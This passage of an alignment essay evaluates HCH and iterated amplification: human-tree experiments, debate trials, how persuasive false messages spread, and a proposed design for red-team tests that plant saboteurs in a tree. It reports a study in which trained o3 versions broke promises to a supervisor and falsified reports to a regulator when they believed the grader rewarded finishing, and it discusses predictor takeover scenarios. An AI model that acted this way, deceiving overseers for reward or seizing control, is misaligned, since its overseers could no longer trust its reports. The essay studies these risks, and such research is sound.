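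Replacing people with models adds a different kind of risk. Hubinger assesses proposals separately on outer and inner alignment. A proposal is outer aligned if a model that met the training goal perfectly would be trying to do what people want, and inner aligned if the trained model actually pursues that goal. A human tree gives some evidence about outer alignment, because it shows roughly what perfect imitations would do. It gives almost none about inner alignment, because its workers are people rather than trained neural networks.

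A hostile input is a question or document that makes a worker act against Hugh's interests. It might contain a proof, which seems sound, that the reader will suffer terribly unless he gives a certain reply. Hugh's team can avoid asking such questions, but a rival AI could search for a harmless-looking message that leads the workers to write the dangerous question themselves. A filter that checks only what enters the tree would miss that question. Ought's malicious experts tried to mislead the judges, but the judges were all trying to get the answer right.

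### People as stand-ins for future models

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argued for experiments in which people play every role, including those that AI will eventually fill. No AI at the time could hold a serious debate in ordinary language, but researchers could already study whether human judges can tell which debater is honest, and debate works only if they can. AI models can now play the debaters, so this reason for using people in their place applies mainly to abilities that models still lack.

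Two informal trials of debate show how such experiments can mislead. In one game, two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them lies about it to a judge who cannot see it. At the end, each may reveal one pixel, the only evidence that has to be genuine. The honest debater usually won. But a judge can ruin the game by giving each side 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because people struggle to invent details that quickly. An AI might not, so the game can make honesty look stronger than it is. In another trial, about a question in theoretical computer science, the judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the mistake. This problem was easy to fix by letting the judge ask questions.

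Experimenters can score only questions with known answers, so it matters a great deal whether people who judge well in one subject also judge well in others. Irving and Askell listed this as an open question. They worried most about a false success, in which a method that does not work appears to work in an experiment. For example, human liars may lack practice or enthusiasm, which would make the judges look better than they are.

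Christiano, a donor to Ought and a member of its board, had more specific reasons for supporting it. He thought that a model trained to maximise a score behaves, at best, like an expert with an incentive to maximise it, so human experts with the same incentive are a useful substitute for the model. He wanted factored evaluation to work at scale with people before AI was capable enough to take part. Researchers might then train models to replace the people in Ought's experiments. He expected to substantially revise or reject the scheme along the way, and so to need fewer trials later, when mistakes would be more dangerous.

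When a reader asked whether economists had already studied how to get honest work from experts, the reply was that economists usually assume someone eventually sees the outcome. Existing institutions rely on a trusted expert, a trusted person who can follow the expert's reasoning, or results that show who was right. Institutions seem to do badly without any of these, which is the case Ought was trying to study.

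### Why success and failure count differently

In a discussion of Ought's work, one supporter of factored cognition said he didn't expect a few people to solve the hardest exercises in a textbook they had never read, and he didn't think Ought expected it either. He thought Ought had picked tasks where success would help build a safety argument, but failure wouldn't show that the idea was wrong. A larger tree might succeed where a small one failed, and so might one that automated much of the work or reused old answers.

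Some invented numbers make the asymmetry clearer. Say that you start out 50% confident in the factored cognition hypothesis:

| Task | Chance of success if the hypothesis is true | Chance if it is false | Your confidence after success | Your confidence after failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very hard | 5% | 1% | 83% | 49% |
| Easier | 90% | 30% | 75% | 12.5% |

Success on the very hard task would be impressive, but you should expect failure 97% of the time, and failure would teach you almost nothing. The easier task is far more useful because either result would change your mind a lot.

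Critics can fairly complain if supporters explain away failure on the easier task too, for example by saying that the workers had no training or the turns were too short. If failure in a feasible experiment would not lower confidence in the hypothesis, success cannot raise it, because confidence beforehand must equal the average of confidence after each possible result, weighted by how likely that result is.

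At least one leading supporter, Christiano, seemed to think that failure would matter. Wentworth, whose experience of companies had led him to expect Ought's experiments to fail, recalled asking Christiano in 2019 what he would do when they did. Christiano said he would go back to more foundational research, and Wentworth thought in 2022 that he basically had.

I would count it as a serious failure if a team practised together for some weeks on tasks that supporters of HCH had agreed were fair, and its scores on new tasks then barely improved when its budget rose from 100 turns to 10,000. To find out why, experimenters could give a second team decompositions that experts wrote in advance. If the second team succeeds, ordinary workers can do the pieces but cannot find the right way to split the task. If it fails too, either the pieces are too hard for short turns or the experts also could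 not split the task. These results would not prove that a billion-person tree must fail, but supporters would need a specific reason to expect a sudden improvement beyond 10,000 turns.

Tests of safety, by contrast, are more informative when the tree fails. If a few volunteers with an afternoon's practice can mislead a small tree, a much more capable AI probably can too. If they can't, that is only mildly reassuring. Irving and Askell similarly said that a negative result might be easier to believe than a positive one, since they expected alignment to become harder as AI improved. Adding workers might make up for a lack of ability, but it is less clear that it would make a tree harder to deceive, because it also gives an attacker more people to target.

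### How false messages could spread

Wentworth's main safety worry is that messages could reach the top of the tree because they are persuasive, whether or not they are true, even if everyone means well. Suppose a worker far down the tree ignores his question and instead argues that whoever asked the original question urgently needs to know something else. If the argument is persuasive, the worker above passes it on. A huge tree produces many such messages, and people at every level choose which ones to pass up, so those that reach the top are the most persuasive out of an enormous number.

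One commenter on a related discussion thought the dangerous messages would look like ordinary human enthusiasms rather than hypnotic nonsense. People would naturally repair these ideas, because someone who receives a garbled version of an appealing idea tends to pass on a cleaner one.

A rough calculation shows what determines the outcome. Let each worker ask b subquestions. Let ε be the chance that a worker starts such a message, and p the chance that the next worker up passes it on. In a tree with L levels, the expected number that reach the final answer is

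ε × (1 + bp + (bp)² + … + (bp)ᴸ⁻¹)

If bp is below 1, messages from deep in the tree die out. If it is above 1, each extra level makes things worse. In the ten-level tree, where b is 10, suppose that one worker in a million starts a message:

| Chance that a worker passes it on | Messages expected in the final answer |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.000002 |
| 10% | 0.00001 |
| 20% | 0.001 |
| 50% | 2.4 |

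The average chance can be misleading, though. Suppose 99% of the messages have a 5% chance of moving up at each level and the other 1% have a 90% chance. The average is about 6%, which looks safe, but we would expect more than four messages to reach the top, nearly all of them from the persuasive 1%. Because of this selection effect, which Wentworth described, an experiment that plants typical mistakes could badly underestimate the danger.

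Wentworth thought that copies of himself would probably watch for this, but he distrusted that judgment because most people would say the same of themselves and most would be wrong. He expected even honest workers to play down evidence against their own answers, which would help those answers spread.

Another suggestion was to let workers run experiments, so that a persuasive claim would also have to pass a test. Wentworth said this would make him a lot more optimistic. Experiments help with claims about chemistry or software, for example, but they would help less with a claim that Hugh ought to care about something else, because no experiment could refute it.

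### Good workers in a harmful system

A tree might also do harm that no single worker could recognise. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky imagines workers who live for one day, start out knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening. The tree has to invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that nobody can understand properly without calculus. Yudkowsky could see no way for the workers to do this except by blindly carrying out the steps of a larger program. In that case, as in his comparison with the Chinese Room, the workers' decency would not help prevent the harm.

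Christiano agreed that good parts do not guarantee a good whole. He argued that systems become misaligned because some process inside them searches hard for results that people do not want. He hoped to start with weak workers that contain no such process, combine them without creating one, and repeat. He conceded that his scheme would be left with the original problem if the combined workers could become more capable only by running a harmful search. The dispute is therefore about whether thinking can be divided. Christiano offered to "actually run the experiment", although not with Yudkowsky's example of inventing new algorithms, which was far beyond machine learning in 2018.

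Hubinger responds to this kind of worry by proposing rules for the people in HCH, such as not running arbitrary programs they do not understand. One reader doubted that such rules are enough, because human societies are also made up of people and often do things that no sensible individual would choose.

Rules also limit what HCH can do. Another reader pointed out that HCH is trivially safe if its workers may answer only simple arithmetic questions, so a claim that it is aligned means little without a claim about how much it can do. Hubinger agreed and said that an HCH of carefully instructed people was more likely to be uncompetitive than unaligned, and that there were many valid reasons to expect it to be uncompetitive.

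How much the rules reduce the workers' ability depends on the problem. For some problems, the only known method may be to search a vast number of candidates for the one that people rate most highly. Workers who are not allowed to search will fail at these problems, but searching could turn up a candidate that merely looks good, which is the problem that imitation was meant to avoid.

Experimenters could measure part of this trade-off directly. Two groups would work on the same tasks with the same budget, but workers in one group could not carry out a procedure unless they could explain what it was for. The difference in scores would estimate how much this rule lowers performance. Judges could also check how often workers in the group without the rule lost track of what they were doing. If this rarely happened, the tasks were too easy to test Yudkowsky's objection.

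### What an imitation has to preserve

Yudkowsky was nonetheless excited by one part of the proposal, which was that a perfect imitation of a good person would have that person's motives and nothing extra. Ordinary training cannot guarantee this. In his example, a developer can easily check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube. It is much harder to check that the program was built to do only that and doesn't, for example, also manipulate the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals.

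He worries about how quickly this advantage disappears when the imitation is imperfect. He would still largely trust a model that behaved exactly like Christiano with five fewer IQ points, if the developers somehow knew that this was the only difference. But if they knew only that people could not tell the model from Christiano, he would have no assurance about anything people cannot detect. A human tree provides no evidence about this, because its nodes are real people rather than imitations.

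Christiano did not expect perfect imitation. He planned to have a smarter overseer inspect the reasoning of each weaker model, and to develop ways to find situations where a model would behave badly. He considered both hard, and wrote that if someone convinced him either was impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

Michael Cohen is much more confident about imitation. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) note that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A model that did both would be a terrible imitation of any person, so training a model to be harder to distinguish from a person pushes it away from such behaviour.

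Cohen and Hutter then answer six counterarguments. In one, a very good predictor contains a part that decides what to think about. This part has the goal of predicting accurately, realises that power would help, and seizes control of the world. They reply that nothing the part has done has ever had a visible effect outside the computation, so the simplest account of its own actions is that their effects stop when the prediction is complete. It would therefore have no reason to consider what it could do to the outside world.

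This argument is a good defence of a single model that imitates a single person, but it applies less well to a tree. Later rounds of iterated amplification imitate something more like a vast organisation than an unaided person. No such organisation has ever existed, so the claim that no human has behaved in a certain way is little evidence of how one would behave. The argument also doesn't address Yudkowsky's objection about faithful workers in a harmful system.

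On a less demanding view, the nodes need only be honest and easy to consult, not aligned. A worker who multiplies 3 by 5,019 does not need to care about Hugh's welfare. If he answers honestly, and is easy enough to consult that Hugh can ask several workers and compare their answers, then Hugh can supply the values himself. Rohin Shah similarly imagines nodes that simply try to do the task and have none of a person's other wants.

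This seems right for arithmetic, but some questions that depend on values get passed down to workers lower in the tree. A worker who compares two transit routes has to decide how much noise matters, and may do so without noticing. Honest answers can also mislead when combined, as genuine quotations sometimes did in Ought's last experiment.

Corrigibility, or leaving people in control, may be just as hard to divide into small pieces. Wei Dai won $5,000 in *Prize for probable problems*, a 2018 contest for criticisms of amplification, for a post and discussion that included the difficulty of learning corrigibility this way. For example, a worker who sees only one function of a program cannot tell whether the whole program would stop its owner from switching it off.

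### Nodes that learn to please a grader

Even honesty may be difficult to get from a node trained by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs. The model may learn to do what it predicts the grader will reward instead of what its developers want. As long as the grader rewards the right things, such a model behaves identically to one that does what its developers want.

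To tell them apart, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) changed what models believed about the grader. It took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that contained no safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leaders want honesty, while the other learned the reverse.

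Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, in a programming task that it could finish only by using the tool. They broke the promise this often:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78 during training. In a second test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying reports to a regulator, the gap was again small for the early version and large for the late one. Models that had learned to cheat on programming tests when Redwood Research trained them also followed the supposed grader more than the original models did, even on harmless questions of style.

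The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it predicted would earn a reward. If such a model filled a node in the tree, it might answer honestly whenever it predicted that someone would check for honesty, and otherwise tell the worker above it whatever sounded convincing. An experiment that scored the tree against an answer key might never reveal this, because the test would look like grading to the model. The dishonest answers would appear on questions that nobody can score, which are the reason for building the tree.

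The evidence comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust the documents many times before the method worked reliably, and they can't rule out that the extra training changed the models in other ways. OpenAI did not release these versions, and safety training might reduce the effect, so I would not take 87% as an estimate for any current product. But the trend is worrying for anyone who wants to apply results from people to models. Ought's volunteers may also have wanted to please the experimenters, but they had not been trained through a long series of scored attempts.

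A node trained purely to imitate Hugh would face less pressure to please a rater. But the strongest available models have had a lot of reinforcement learning, so a developer who trains one of them to imitate Hugh cannot assume that its earlier habits are gone. In Christiano's max-HCHᴬ, the pressure to please a rater is part of the design.

### Planting faults in a tree

Researchers can test resistance to bad workers and bad messages by planting them and recording how far the damage spreads. Many of these tests would work with human nodes, and researchers could repeat them with models.

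In the simplest design, the experimenters secretly recruit some of the workers and pay each recruit a bonus if the tree gives a particular wrong answer. They run trees in which 0%, 1%, 5% and 10% of the workers are recruits, then compare the final answers. They also run trees in which the same number of workers make random mistakes, to separate the effect of dishonesty from that of incompetence. A single recruit at the top of the tree can ruin the final answer, so the experimenters should report where in the tree the recruits were.

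Tree size matters even more. If 1% of the workers are recruits and wrong final answers become rarer as the tree grows from 10 turns to 100 and then 1,000, that would be the first direct evidence that more nodes can make a tree safer. If wrong answers become more common, someone would have to explain why a billion nodes would be any different.

In a second experiment, researchers would plant persuasive false messages among the replies and count how often the next worker passes them on. Suppose workers pass on 10 of 200 messages, a rate of 5% with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.5% to 9%. In a tree where everyone asks ten subquestions, messages start to multiply at a rate of 10%, which is above the whole interval. Learning this by waiting for rare messages to arise would have taken millions of ordinary turns.

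The planted messages must be persuasive, because a few very persuasive ones can matter more than all the rest. Recruits should therefore compete to write the message that travels furthest through the tree, improving the ones that work over several rounds, and should be free to use the best available AI. The experimenters should follow each message through several levels, since messages that survive the first level may have a much better chance at the second. Warning the workers about planted messages would make them more careful than usual, so half of the trees should get no specific warning.

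Experimenters could test for hidden side effects by having the tree review, for example, a transit plan that meets every requirement but contains a clause that quietly gives one contractor control of future repairs. The score would be how often an objection to the clause reaches the final answer. If a worker notices the clause but nobody above passes on the warning, a true and important message has failed to spread, which is the opposite of Wentworth's problem. Obfuscated arguments would be a harder version of this test, since not even the person who planted the flaw would know where it was.

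For trees of models, researchers could borrow the method of Højmark and colleagues. They would give two copies of the node model opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards, build a tree from each copy and ask both trees the same questions. If the answers differ systematically, the beliefs have affected the tree as a whole. Comparing the trees with single nodes would show whether the tree reduces or increases the effect. Agreement would be harder to interpret, because the models might have failed to recall the planted belief while working.

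Participants in these experiments could agree in advance to work with colleagues who may be dishonest, so the deception need not be unethical. Even a careful series of tests would only set a minimum for the damage an attacker could do, because a more capable system might think of a message that none of the recruits did.
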